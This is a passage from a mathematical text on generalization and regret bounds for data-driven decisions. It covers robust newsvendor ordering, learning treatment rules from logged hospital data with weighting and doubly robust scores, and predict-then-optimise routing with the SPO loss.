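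The Lipschitz norm K of a rule's cost is the most that the cost can change per unit of change in the data. Moving probability by an average distance ρ therefore raises the expected cost by at most ρK. Gao's *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that the worst case equals the sample cost plus ρK if the data are unbounded and the cost attains its steepest slope far from the sample. Under these conditions, robust optimisation is the same as ordinary optimisation with a penalty on the Lipschitz norm.

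For a newsvendor with the same unit costs for all items, the norm is $\max(o,u)\sqrt{\|w\|^2+1}$, so the penalty grows with the size of the weights. With max(o, u) = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a weight vector of length 3 adds 0.32 to the sample cost and one of length 1 adds 0.14, so the longer vector is worth choosing only if it saves at least 0.18 per order. The bound is also specific to each rule, whereas contraction gives one complexity for the whole class.

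The equality can fail here because demand cannot be negative, so the data cannot always move in the steepest direction. Gao proves that the worst case still adds at least min(o, u)/max(o, u) of the full penalty, and compensates by multiplying ρ by the inverse of this ratio. With unit costs of 1 and 3, ρ has to be three times as large.

Earlier guarantees chose ρ large enough that the true distribution lay within distance ρ of the sample. For d-dimensional data with d above 2, ρ then falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data. Gao's bound for the newsvendor requires a ρ of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithms, so halving ρ takes roughly four times as much data. For linear prediction with a Lipschitz loss, an argument based on Rademacher complexity removes the remaining dependence on d. Neither result requires bounded costs, but both require data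 with tails about as light as a normal variable's, which excludes the power-law example.

The Lipschitz norm depends on the steepest cost, however rare. If the distributor treats unit costs as labels that stay fixed when the data move, the ten expensive orders put a factor of 50 into the penalty for all 1,000 orders. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 uses the root mean square of the distances instead of their average. For smooth costs, Gao shows that the penalty is then close to ρ times the root mean square of the slopes over the sample. This would replace the 50 with at most 5.1, but the distributor would first have to smooth the kink in its cost.

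## Choosing who is treated from logged data

The seller and the distributor could use their past data to work out what any other decision would have cost. A hospital cannot do this for its treatments, because its records contain each patient's features $X_i$, the treatment $A_i$ they received and the cost $Y_i$ that followed, but not the cost that would have followed another treatment.

Suppose a hospital wants a rule for deciding which patients with back pain to send on an exercise course. A = 1 for patients who took the course and A = 0 for the others, and the loss is the share of the following year that a patient was unable to work. In the past, doctors sent the 5% of patients who live far away on the course with probability 0.02, and everyone else with probability 0.5.

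Comparing the average costs of the two groups would mislead the hospital if the groups differed in other ways. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, measure this error for GAIN, a welfare-to-work programme in California. Four counties admitted people by lottery with different probabilities, and incomes also differed between counties. In the pooled data, people who were admitted earned $208 more per quarter than the others. Adjusting for each county's true admission probability reduces the estimated effect to $146.

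### Weights in place of missing outcomes

Let $e_a(x)$ be the probability that a patient with features x receives treatment a, known as the propensity score. Inverse-probability weighting estimates the cost of a rule π from the records in which the patient happened to receive the treatment that π recommends:

$$c(\pi,Z_i)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{e_{A_i}(X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

A distant patient who took the course has a weight of 50, because only 1 in 50 such patients took it. The weight has expectation 1 for any rule, since it equals $1/e_a$ with probability $e_a$. The average weighted cost is therefore an unbiased estimate of C(π) if every treatment has a positive probability for every patient and if, among patients with the same features, who gets which treatment is unrelated to what either treatment would cost them. The second condition is called unconfoundedness, and it cannot be confirmed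 from the records. If doctors sent the more motivated patients on the course and did not record motivation, all the bounds below would hold for the wrong quantity.

The price of weighting is noise. Of 10,000 patients, about 500 live far away and only ten of those took the course. If one of the ten was off work for the whole year instead of not at all, the estimated cost of sending everybody rises by 50/10,000 = 0.005. But such weights are rare. Counting patients who did not take the course as zeros, the mean squared weight is the average of $1/e_1$, so the root mean square is

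$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.5}+\frac{0.05}{0.02}}=\sqrt{4.4}\approx2.1.$$

Weighting also gives the lowest possible sample cost, zero, to a rule that assigns every past patient the treatment they did not receive, because that rule agrees with none of the records. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, avoid this problem by rescaling all costs to lie between −1 and 0, so that a rule gains nothing from records it disagrees with. Another remedy is to subtract the average outcome before weighting. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, reports that this improves results in simulations when the average is far from zero.

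The doubly robust score goes further and subtracts a separate prediction for each patient. Let $\hat\mu_a(x)$ be a model's prediction of the cost of treatment a, and $\hat e_a(x)$ an estimate of the propensity score. The score is

$$\hat\Gamma_i(a)=\hat\mu_a(X_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_a(X_i)\big),$$

and the sample cost of a rule is the average of $\hat\Gamma_i(\pi(X_i))$. Write $\mu_a(x)$ for the true expected cost. If the estimates come from other data, the expected error of the score for patients with features x is

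$$\big(\hat\mu_a(x)-\mu_a(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{e_a(x)}{\hat e_a(x)}\Big).$$

The score's bias is zero if either estimate is correct, and small if both are nearly correct. Suppose the course would cost distant patients 0.50 on average, the model predicts 0.45, and the hospital estimates their probability of receiving the course as 0.03 instead of 0.02. The score then averages 0.483, which is closer to 0.50 than the model's 0.45 or the 0.33 from weighting alone.

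The doubly robust score is also less noisy, because the weight now multiplies only the prediction error. If every patient's expected cost is 0.5 and individual costs vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weighted cost of sending everybody on the course has a standard deviation of 0.95. The doubly robust score's standard deviation is 0.21 when the predictions are correct. Weighting alone would need 20 times as many records for the same precision.

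### A bound with the largest weight

The hospital has to limit the rules it considers. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, recounts a 2009 theorem by Jörg Stoye in which the rule with the lowest worst-case regret ignores the data and treats each patient with probability one half. The theorem applies when a feature is continuous, so that no two patients are alike, and there is no limit on the rules or on how the effect varies with the feature. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, instead measure regret against the best rule in a class of finite VC dimension d. For example, d = 10 for the class of rules that treat everyone whose weighted sum of nine features exceeds a threshold.

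For two treatments, the weighted cost of π equals the cost of treating nobody plus $g_i\,\pi(X_i)$, where

$$g_i=\frac{A_iY_i}{e_1(X_i)}-\frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{e_0(X_i)}.$$

The cost of treating nobody is the same for every rule and drops out of the complexity, which leaves

$$\hat R_n=\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g_i\,\pi(X_i).$$

The same formula holds for doubly robust scores, with $g_i=\hat\Gamma_i(1)-\hat\Gamma_i(0)$. The treatment decisions form yes-or-no patterns, as in the pricing problem, and each patient has a weight, as in the distributor's problem.

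The simplest way to handle the weights is to replace them all with the largest. Contraction then gives $\max_i|g_i|$ times the complexity of the patterns, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Kitagawa and Tetenov's theorem has this form. If costs lie in an interval of length M centred at zero and no treatment has a probability below η, the expected regret is at most

$$C_1\,\frac M\eta\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

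where the constant $C_1$ is the same for all problems but they do not give its value. If the course has room for only a share K of all patients and a lottery decides when too many qualify, 1/η becomes 1/η + 1/K.

They also prove that no method can have a worst-case expected regret below about $0.03\,M\sqrt{d/n}$ once n is at least 16d. The proof uses d types of patient that the rules can treat in any combination, with treatment either helping or harming each type by the same amount γ. Each type has about n/d records, so its average treatment effect is uncertain by about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If γ is of that size, any method gets the direction wrong for a fixed share of the types, and patients of those types do worse by γ. The upper bound's dependence on n and d therefore cannot be improved. But the lower bound does not contain 1/η, so it does not settle whether the upper bound must include the largest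 weight.

The question hardly matters in an experiment. Kitagawa and Tetenov apply their method to 11,204 adults from a trial of job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, which admitted two thirds of applicants at random. The largest weight is 3 and the root mean square over both groups is 2.1, compared with 50 and 2.5 in the hospital's records. The best linear rule on education and previous earnings would train 90% of applicants, with an estimated gain of $1,408 per person over 30 months, compared with $1,157 for training everybody. The larger figure is likely to be too high because it is a maximum over many rules.

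### Second moments at a single scale

As in the distributor's problem, we can keep the weights inside the sum. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns to $(en/d)^d$. After we subtract $g_i/2$ from every entry, Massart's lemma gives

$$\hat R_n\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng_i^2}\;\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(en/d)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 patients, d = 10 and costs between 0 and 1, twice this bound is 0.32. Using the largest weight instead of the root mean square would give 6.3, which is uninformative because costs never exceed 1. Reducing 6.3 to 0.32 by collecting more data would take almost 400 times as many records, even before counting the growth of the logarithm.

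Swaminathan and Joachims had a bound of this kind for randomised rules and any number of actions. They have online advertising and search in mind, where a company knows the probabilities because its own software chose at random. They clip the weights at a maximum M, and because their costs are never positive, clipping can only make a rule look worse. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

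$$C(\pi)\;\le\;\hat C_M(\pi)+\sqrt{\frac{18\,\hat V(\pi)\,Q}n}+\frac{15MQ}{n-1},\qquad Q=\ln\frac{10\,N_\infty(1/n)}\delta.$$

$\hat C_M(\pi)$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ are the average and sample variance of the clipped costs. $N_\infty(1/n)$ is a covering number for the clipped costs divided by M on 2n records. Two rules count as close only if these scaled costs differ by at most 1/n on every record.

The bound uses each rule's own variance, so it is tighter for rules that stay close to past practice. Swaminathan and Joachims use this in a method that minimises $\hat C_M(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\hat V(\pi)/n}$ for a chosen λ, and so avoids rules that rely on rarely given treatments. The bound still depends on the largest weight, but that weight is now divided by n instead of $\sqrt n$. Suppose the hospital's rules treat everyone above some threshold of one feature. With 10,000 records, M = 50 and 95%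 confidence, the variance term is at most 0.35 and the term with M is 1.14. The term with M becomes the smaller one only with more than 100,000 records.

For yes-or-no rules, using a cover this fine amounts to counting every pattern, so Q grows like $d\ln(n/d)$ and the bound has the same logarithm as Massart's lemma. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) compares chaining, which gives $M\sqrt{d/n}$, with counting patterns, which gives $M\sqrt{d\ln(en/d)/n}$. With d = 10 and 10,000 records, the logarithm increases the bound by a factor of 2.8.

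For richer classes, the loss affects the power of n. Let the Hamming distance between two rules be the share of patients whom they treat differently, and let $N_H(\varepsilon)$ be the largest covering number at this distance over all finite lists of patients. Suppose that $\ln N_H(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^{-\omega}$ with ω below ½. At the single scale ε = 1/n this is $n^\omega$, so a bound of the form $\sqrt{V\ln N_H(1/n)/n}$ falls only as $n^{-(1-\omega)/2}$, which approaches $n^{-1/4}$ as ω approaches ½. The entropy integral over all scales stays finite:

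$$\kappa(\Pi)=\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln N_H(\varepsilon^2)}\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^1\varepsilon^{-\omega}\,d\varepsilon=\frac1{1-\omega}\;<\;2.$$

For a million records and ω = 0.49, $n^{-(1-\omega)/2}$ is 0.029 and $\kappa(\Pi)/\sqrt n$ is 0.002, before constants.

### Chaining with weights

Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, combine the second moment with this integral. Chaining needs a distance that takes the weights into account. For two treatments, theirs is

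$$I(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i:\,\pi_1(X_i)\ne\pi_2(X_i)}g_i^2}{\max_{\pi_a,\pi_b}\sum_{i:\,\pi_a(X_i)\ne\pi_b(X_i)}g_i^2}}.$$

With more treatments, the difference between the scores of the two recommended treatments replaces $g_i$. The denominator keeps every distance at or below 1.

This distance can be very different from the Hamming distance. Suppose all the hospital's costs are equal in size and two rules disagree only about the ten distant patients who took the course. The Hamming distance between the rules is 0.001. But each of the ten patients has a squared weight of 2,500, compared with 4 for a patient who lives nearby, so the ten make up 39% of the sum of squares. If the class includes "treat everybody" and "treat nobody", the denominator is this sum and the weighted distance is √0.39 = 0.63.

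Even so, the weights do not increase the covering numbers. Make a new list of patients in which each one appears in proportion to their $g_i^2$. The share of this longer list on which two rules disagree is exactly the square of their weighted distance. $N_H$ is the largest covering number over all lists, including this one, and therefore

$$N_I(\varepsilon)\;\le\;N_H(\varepsilon^2).$$

The weights now affect only the overall scale of the bound.

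The chain runs backwards, as in the refined version for prices. It replaces each rule with approximations whose distances halve at each level, and level $j$ uses at most $N_I(2^{-j})$ rules.

Zhou and colleagues use separate steps only up to level $\tfrac12(1-\omega)\log_2n$, then jump to level $J=(1-\omega)\log_2n$, with both levels rounded to whole numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder beyond J is at most of order $n^{-(1-\omega)}$, which is negligible next to $1/\sqrt n$ only if ω < ½. Bounding the jump with Massart's lemma requires the same condition, so they assume ω < ½ even though the entropy integral is finite for any ω below 1. The steps before the jump add up to a multiple of κ(Π) plus a constant.

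The result still contains the second moment on the sample,

$$\mathbb E\,\max_{\pi_a,\pi_b}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\Gamma_i(\pi_a(X_i))-\Gamma_i(\pi_b(X_i))\big)^2,$$

where Γ is the doubly robust score with the true μ and e. The maximum is inside the expectation, so it picks the pair of rules that looks most variable on each sample. We would like the true second moment of the most variable pair,

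$$V_*=\max_{\pi_a,\pi_b}\mathbb E\big(\Gamma(\pi_a(X))-\Gamma(\pi_b(X))\big)^2.$$

A version of Talagrand's inequality by Giné and Koltchinskii bounds the excess by $8UR$, where U is the largest possible difference between scores and R is the complexity of the differences. (This resembles a contraction bound, because the square function has a slope of at most 2U between −U and U.) R falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so the excess changes the bound only by a term of order $n^{-3/4}$. The largest weight affects only this smaller term, through U.

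Talagrand's inequality also helps with the probability of failure. McDiarmid's inequality would bring back the largest weight, but Bousquet's version of Talagrand's replaces it with $V_*$. With probability at least 1 − 2δ and for large enough n, the regret is at most

$$\Big(54.4\sqrt2\,\kappa(\Pi)+435.2+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{V_*}n}.$$

Because $V_*$ depends on differences between rules, patients whom all rules treat alike contribute nothing to it. If the hospital considers only rules that never send distant patients on the course, $V_*$ falls from 6.4 to 3.8 for costs of size 1, and the weight of 50 is never used.

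Athey and Wager had already proved a bound for two treatments with a second moment in place of the largest weight. They also show that this is the right quantity. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2(x)$ and the least favourable distribution of features, the regret of any method is in the limit at least

$$0.33\,\sqrt{\frac{S\,d}n},\qquad S=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\sigma^2(X)}{e_1(X)\,e_0(X)}\right].$$

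This holds when treatment effects are of order $1/\sqrt n$. Smaller effects hardly matter, and with larger ones it soon becomes clear whom to treat, so regret can fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$, as *Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (2017) shows for a fixed distribution. Athey and Wager add that their technique would also remove the largest weight from Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound, which would then depend on the mean of $Y^2/(e_1e_0)$. That mean can still be far above S when $Y$ is large compared with its noise.

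### The size of the constants

The smallest interesting case has VC dimension $d=1$, $V_*=1$ and 95% confidence, so δ = 0.025. Zhou and colleagues show that κ(Π) is at most $2.5\sqrt d$. The three terms in the bracket are then 192, 435 and 2.7, which add up to 630, so the bound drops below 1 only at about 630² ≈ 397,000 observations. The true figure is about 657,000, because the constant 435.2 in the 2018 text lacks a factor of √2 that is present one step earlier in the proof and should be 615.5. Zhou and colleagues say that the constants can be tightened.

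The rules that treat everyone above a threshold of one feature have VC dimension 1, which Athey and Wager (2021) set aside as the trivial case in which everybody gets the same treatment. We can find a much better constant for these threshold rules. As with prices, the complexity is the average highest point of a random walk, divided by n, but the step for patient i now has size $|g_i|$. By Lévy's inequality, the highest point exceeds any level t with at most twice the probability that the end of the walk does. The average highest point is therefore at most the average distance between the end and the start, which is at most $\sqrt{\sum_ig_i^2}$. If the propensities are known, this gives an expected regret of at most $2\sqrt{V_*/n}$, with 2 in place of 630.

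The table shows the bounds for the hospital's 10,000 records with costs of at most 1. The last row is the leading term of the 95% bound, with the constants as stated, and the other rows are bounds on expected regret.

| Bound | One threshold, d = 1 | Nine features, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns counted, largest weight | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Patterns counted, root mean square weight | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Random walk, root mean square weight | 0.05 | |
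| Entropy integral (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 26 |

Replacing the largest of the weights with their root mean square makes the bound usable, but removing the logarithm makes it much looser at any realistic sample size, as it did for prices.

### Decision trees

Hospitals and public agencies often want a rule that staff can apply without a computer. A decision tree asks each patient a short series of questions, such as whether they are over 50, and the last answer determines the treatment. With L levels of questions, a tree has at most $2^L-1$ questions and $2^L$ end points, or leaves. For p features and m treatments, Zhou and colleagues prove that

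$$\ln N_H(\varepsilon)\;\le\;(2^L-1)\ln p+2^L\ln m+(2^L-1)\ln\Big(\frac L\varepsilon+1\Big).$$

The terms correspond to the choices that define a tree. Each question uses one of p features, and each leaf assigns one of m treatments. The thresholds are continuous, so the cover rounds them. Working down from the top of the tree, it allows each threshold L/ε + 1 positions, spaced so that at most a share ε/L of the patients who reach the question lie between neighbouring positions. Rounding then sends at most a share ε/L of all patients the wrong way at each level, and at most a share ε over L levels.

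The entropy integral is at most

$$\kappa(\Pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{(2^L-1)\ln p+2^L\ln m}+\tfrac43L^{1/4}\sqrt{2^L-1}.$$

For two levels, 28 features and two treatments, this is 6.3. Raising the number of features to 28,000 increases it only to 8.5, while keeping 28 features and using five levels increases it to 22. It therefore grows much faster with tree depth than with the number of features.

Athey and Wager fit two-level trees to the GAIN data, which cover 19,170 people and 28 features. They set the cost of the programme at $140 per person per quarter, close to its average benefit, so that a rule can produce a net gain only by choosing the right people. The tree based on doubly robust scores improved on random assignment by $81 per quarter, and the tree based on inverse-probability weights by $55. Each estimate has a standard error of $28, so the difference is only weak evidence that doubly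 robust scores produced the better rule.

The guarantee holds only for the tree with the lowest sample cost. Common software may miss that tree because it builds trees greedily, one question at a time. Zhou and colleagues find the best tree exactly. Their integer programme took about three hours on a laptop for 500 records, ten features and a tree of depth 3. Their search algorithm handles tens of thousands of records in seconds and millions within hours.

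### Estimated probabilities and cross-fitting

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows the propensity scores. If doctors chose treatments by their own judgement, the hospital has to estimate the propensity scores as well as the predictions $\hat\mu_a$. If it fits both on the same records that it uses to choose the rule, the patients' scores are no longer independent and symmetrisation fails, as it does for any cost function fitted this way.

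Cross-fitting restores the independence. The hospital divides its records into, say, five folds and computes the scores in each fold using models fitted on the other four. Because the models are fitted on separate data, we can apply symmetrisation to each fold in turn and add up the results. Unlike a simple split, this uses every record to choose the rule.

It remains to show that the estimated scores lead to nearly the same choice as the true ones. Leaving out the argument $X_i$, the error of a score is

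$$\hat\Gamma_i(a)-\Gamma_i(a)=(\hat\mu_a-\mu_a)\Big(1-\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}}{e_a}\Big)+\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}\Big(\frac1{\hat e_a}-\frac1{e_a}\Big)\big((Y_i-\mu_a)+(\mu_a-\hat\mu_a)\big).$$

The term that starts with $\hat\mu_a-\mu_a$ has mean zero because the weight $\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}/e_a$ has expectation 1. The term with $Y_i-\mu_a$ has mean zero because it is pure noise. Both therefore behave like the weighted costs above, except that their weights are estimation errors that shrink as the sample grows, so their complexity falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

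The product of $\mu_a-\hat\mu_a$ and the error in the weight does not average out. But the average of its absolute value bounds the error it adds to any rule's estimated value, so searching through many rules does not increase the bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most the product of the two root-mean-square errors. If both errors fall as $n^{-1/4}$, they are 0.1 each at 10,000 records, and their product is 0.01, or $1/\sqrt n$. Zhou and colleagues require the product to fall slightly faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so a large error in one model is acceptable if the other model is accurate enough.

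Inverse-probability weighting with estimated propensities has the same error as the propensity model, 0.1 in this example, because it has no such product. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bounds for this case fall more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ in general, and Tetenov notes that he and Kitagawa do not know whether the bounds are sharp.

In Bastani and colleagues' examples, spurious gains survived sample splitting because the rules were evaluated with a predictive model alone. The doubly robust score uses observed costs to correct the model, but the correction depends on good propensity estimates. Errors matter most when the propensity is small. Estimating 0.55 instead of 0.50 changes the inverse-propensity weight from 2 to 1.8, while estimating 0.03 instead of 0.02 changes it from 50 to 33.

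### Other criteria, weak overlap, adaptive data and many treatments

The rule with the lowest average cost may harm the patients who are already worst off. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, therefore optimise the average outcome of the worst-off share α of the population. In terms of costs, this average equals

$$\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\max\big(Y(\pi(X))-t,\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

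For a fixed t, this is again an expected loss, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/α in Y, so focusing on the worst-off quarter (α = 1/4) can multiply a complexity bound by four. Fan and colleagues estimate the criterion with cross-fitted scores and prove a regret bound with an explicit constant. In the job-training data, rules aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% also did reasonably well by other criteria, while rules aimed at the average could leave the bottom quarter much worse off. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* extends this kind of criterion to cases where people choose their own treatment for reasons the data do not record. In its data on 3,010 young American men, those with the lowest baseline welfare stood to gain most from college.

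Overlap is weak when some probabilities are close to zero. The root mean square weight can then be infinite, for example if the probability of treatment is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across patients. Clipping the weights at a maximum of $M$ makes the mean squared weight in this example finite, at $\ln M+\tfrac12$, and adds a bias of at most $1/(2M)$ for costs of size at most 1. Choosing $M=\sqrt n$ leaves a bias of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ and increases the noise only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln n}$. For the hospital, clipping at 10 would reduce the root mean square weight only from 2.1 to 1.4 and would add a bias of up to 0.04.

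*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) presents a smoother alternative called exponential smoothing, which divides by a power of the probability instead of the probability itself. With a power of ½, the hospital's weight of 50 becomes about 7. Aouali also adds a penalty for uncertainty, much as Swaminathan and Joachims penalise variance. If a treatment has probability zero for some patients, no weighting can make up for the missing data, and only assumptions about the costs can replace it.

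In an adaptive experiment, the treatment probabilities change as results come in. If the course goes well for the first patients, later ones are more likely to take it. Each weighted cost still has the right expectation given the past, provided the hospital records the probabilities. But the records are no longer independent, so the exchange with a ghost sample fails, and the bounds in this section do not carry over directly. Adapting lets the experimenter reduce noise while collecting the data. *Adaptive Experimental Design for Policy Learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on worst-case regret whose leading factor depends on the variances of the outcomes. It also describes a strategy that sets the treatment probabilities according to these variances and matches that factor as the experiment grows.

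With many treatments, large weights are a bigger problem than the richness of the class. Raising the number of treatments from 2 to 1,000 increases the entropy bound for a two-level tree with 28 features only from 6.3 to 8.9. But if past choices were spread evenly over 1,000 treatments, every weight is 1,000 and the root mean square is √1,000 ≈ 32, so the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of treatments. Aouali reduces this need for data with a model in which similar treatments share parameters, so that data on one treatment inform estimates for others. The expected shortfall from the best policy then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, even if past policies never chose some of the treatments, but the guarantee is an average over problems drawn from an assumed prior distribution.

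Aouali also finds that with very large action sets, the main obstacle is often optimisation rather than estimation. On data sets with up to a million actions, a weighted log-likelihood objective, which is easier to optimise, consistently produced better policies than more accurate estimates of cost. All the regret bounds above assume that the solver finds the rule with the lowest sample cost, which it usually does not at this scale.

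## Choosing a route from predicted costs

The hospital knew only what happened under the treatment each patient received. A delivery firm planning routes has better data, because traffic apps record travel times on every road, including those its vans did not use. But the firm doesn't know today's travel times when a van sets off, so it predicts them from features such as the weather and the time of day. A solver then finds the route with the shortest predicted time. The decision rule is the prediction model together with the solver.

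Let $c$ be the vector of true travel times, with one entry per road, and $\hat c$ the predicted vector. A route is a vector $w$ with a 1 for every road it uses and a 0 for every other road, so it takes $c\cdot w$ minutes. Write $w^*(\hat c)$ for the route that the solver returns. The extra time that results from using the prediction instead of the truth is

$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

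Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced this as the "smart predict-then-optimise" loss, or SPO loss. The subtracted term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect the Rademacher complexity.

Suppose route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 40. The van takes the route with the lower predicted time, and the loss is the extra time compared with the faster route. Predictions of 100 minutes for A and 200 for B are far off, but the van still takes A and the loss is zero. If the predictions are 36 and 35 minutes, they are much more accurate, but the van takes B and the loss is 10 minutes. Small changes in the predictions can also change the loss abruptly. If the prediction for A is 35 minutes, lowering the prediction for B from 35.01 to 34.99 raises the loss from 0 to 10. Because of this jump, the loss is not Lipschitz in the predictions, so contraction does not apply directly.

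The SPO loss is not convex either, and finding the model with the smallest sample loss is usually too hard. Firms therefore train their models in other ways, for example by least squares. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds that hold for all models in a class at once, so the bounds apply whichever training method is used.

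### Counting the chosen routes

On a sample of n past trips, a model's losses depend only on the sequence of n routes chosen using its predictions. With K routes in total, there are finitely many such sequences, so Massart's lemma applies. Let ω be the cost range, the largest possible difference in time between the slowest and the fastest route. If the class of models produces N sequences on the sample, its Rademacher complexity is at most $\omega\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$.

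For yes-or-no rules, the VC dimension limited the number of patterns. The Natarajan dimension does the same for more than two options. Take some past trips and assign two different routes to each. The class shatters these trips if, for every way of picking one of the two routes for each trip, some model leads to exactly those routes. The Natarajan dimension $d_N$ is the largest number of trips that the class can shatter in this sense, for the most favourable assignment. With only two routes it equals the VC dimension. Natarajan's lemma says that N is at most $(nK^2)^{d_N}$, which gives

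$$R_n\;\le\;\omega\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_N\ln(nK^2)}n}.$$

A linear model predicts costs $\hat c=Bx$, where B is a matrix with d rows, one per road, and p columns, one per feature. The Natarajan dimension of this class of models is at most dp. El Balghiti and colleagues get this from a theorem on linear classification, but a short argument shows why it holds. On trip i, a model predicts a lower cost for route $g_1$ than for route $g_2$ if $(Bx_i)\cdot(g_1-g_2)$ is negative. This expression is linear in the dp entries of B, so its sign depends on which side of a plane through the origin B lies. Ignoring ties, such comparisons can shatter at most dp points in dp dimensions.

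A van drives from the north-west corner to the south-east corner of a town whose streets form a 5-by-5 grid of junctions, heading only east or south. The grid has 40 roads and 70 possible routes. With five features, the Natarajan dimension is at most 200. Twice the complexity bound is 1.7 times the cost range for a sample of 10,000 trips, which is too large to be informative, and 0.19 times the range for a million trips.

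Two changes tighten the bound. Centring the losses halves it, as it did for prices. We can also replace the 40 roads with the 16 blocks they enclose. The difference between any two routes is a sum of loops around the blocks between them, so only 16 combinations of the 40 predictions affect the choice of route. This reduces the Natarajan dimension from 200 to 80. With both changes, the bound is 0.53 times the range for 10,000 trips and 0.06 times the range for a million. El Balghiti and colleagues report that later work by Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao improves the original bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$.

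Counting works less well when the feasible set has no corners. El Balghiti and colleagues cover such a set with balls of radius 1/n and count the balls. If no point in the set is further than ρ from the origin, twice the complexity is at most about

$$4d\,\omega\sqrt{\frac{2p\ln(2n\rho d)}n}.$$

With d = 40, p = 5 and ρ = 1, this is 2.2 times the cost range even for a million observations.

### How far a small change in the prediction moves the decision

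Curved sets have an advantage that counting does not capture. Suppose a taxi firm can park a waiting car anywhere within 1 km of a station. Moving the car by a vector $w$ changes the cost of the next pick-up by $c\cdot w$, where $c$ varies from day to day. Given a prediction $\hat c$ of $c$, the best place is 1 km from the station in the direction opposite to $\hat c$. A small error in $\hat c$ turns this direction only slightly if $\hat c$ is long, but can send the car to the other side of the station if $\hat c$ is close to zero.

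To make this precise, we need a measure of curvature. A set S is μ-strongly convex if, for any two of its points $w_1$ and $w_2$ and any λ between 0 and 1, it contains the whole ball of radius

$$\frac\mu2\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2$$

around the point $\lambda w_1+(1-\lambda)w_2$. A disc of radius r has μ = 1/r. A polygon has μ = 0, because a point on one of its sides has no ball around it that stays inside.

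Write $w^*$ for the solver's choice at $\hat c$, and let w be any other point of S. Go a fraction λ of the way from $w^*$ to w, and then move against $\hat c$ by the radius of the ball. The end point is still in S, so its predicted cost is no lower than that of $w^*$:

$$\lambda\,\hat c\cdot(w-w^*)-\frac\mu2\lambda(1-\lambda)\|w-w^*\|^2\|\hat c\|\;\ge\;0.$$

Dividing by λ and letting it go to zero gives

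$$\hat c\cdot(w-w^*)\;\ge\;\frac\mu2\,\|\hat c\|\,\|w-w^*\|^2.$$

The predicted cost therefore rises at least quadratically with distance from the solver's choice, and it rises faster when $\hat c$ is longer.

Now take two predictions $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ with choices $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let τ be the length of the shorter prediction. Apply the inequality to $\hat c_1$ with $w=w_2$ and to $\hat c_2$ with $w=w_1$, and add the results:

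$$\mu\tau\,\|w_1-w_2\|^2\;\le\;(\hat c_2-\hat c_1)\cdot(w_1-w_2)\;\le\;\|\hat c_1-\hat c_2\|\,\|w_1-w_2\|.$$

Dividing by $\mu\tau\|w_1-w_2\|$ leaves

$$\|w_1-w_2\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\hat c_1-\hat c_2\|}{\mu\,\min(\|\hat c_1\|,\|\hat c_2\|)}.$$

For the taxi firm, μ = 1, and the two sides are equal when both predictions have the same length. A change of 0.1 in the prediction moves the car by at most 100 metres if both predictions have length 1, but can move it a kilometre if they have length 0.1.

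### A loss with a margin

The SPO loss changes by at most $\|c\|$ times the change in the decision. Its slope is therefore at most $\|c\|/(\mu\|\hat c\|)$, which has no limit near $\hat c=0$. El Balghiti and colleagues deal with this by charging extra for short predictions. Let ω(c) be the difference between the highest and the lowest cost in S when the true vector is c, and choose a margin γ > 0. The margin loss is

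$$\ell^\gamma(\hat c,c)=\begin{cases}\ell(\hat c,c)&\text{if }\|\hat c\|>\gamma\\[4pt]\dfrac{\|\hat c\|}\gamma\,\ell(\hat c,c)+\Big(1-\dfrac{\|\hat c\|}\gamma\Big)\,\omega(c)&\text{if }\|\hat c\|\le\gamma.\end{cases}$$

It is never below the SPO loss, and it rises to the worst possible loss as the prediction shrinks to zero.

To find its Lipschitz constant, take two predictions inside the margin, with $\hat c_1$ the shorter one. The difference between their margin losses is

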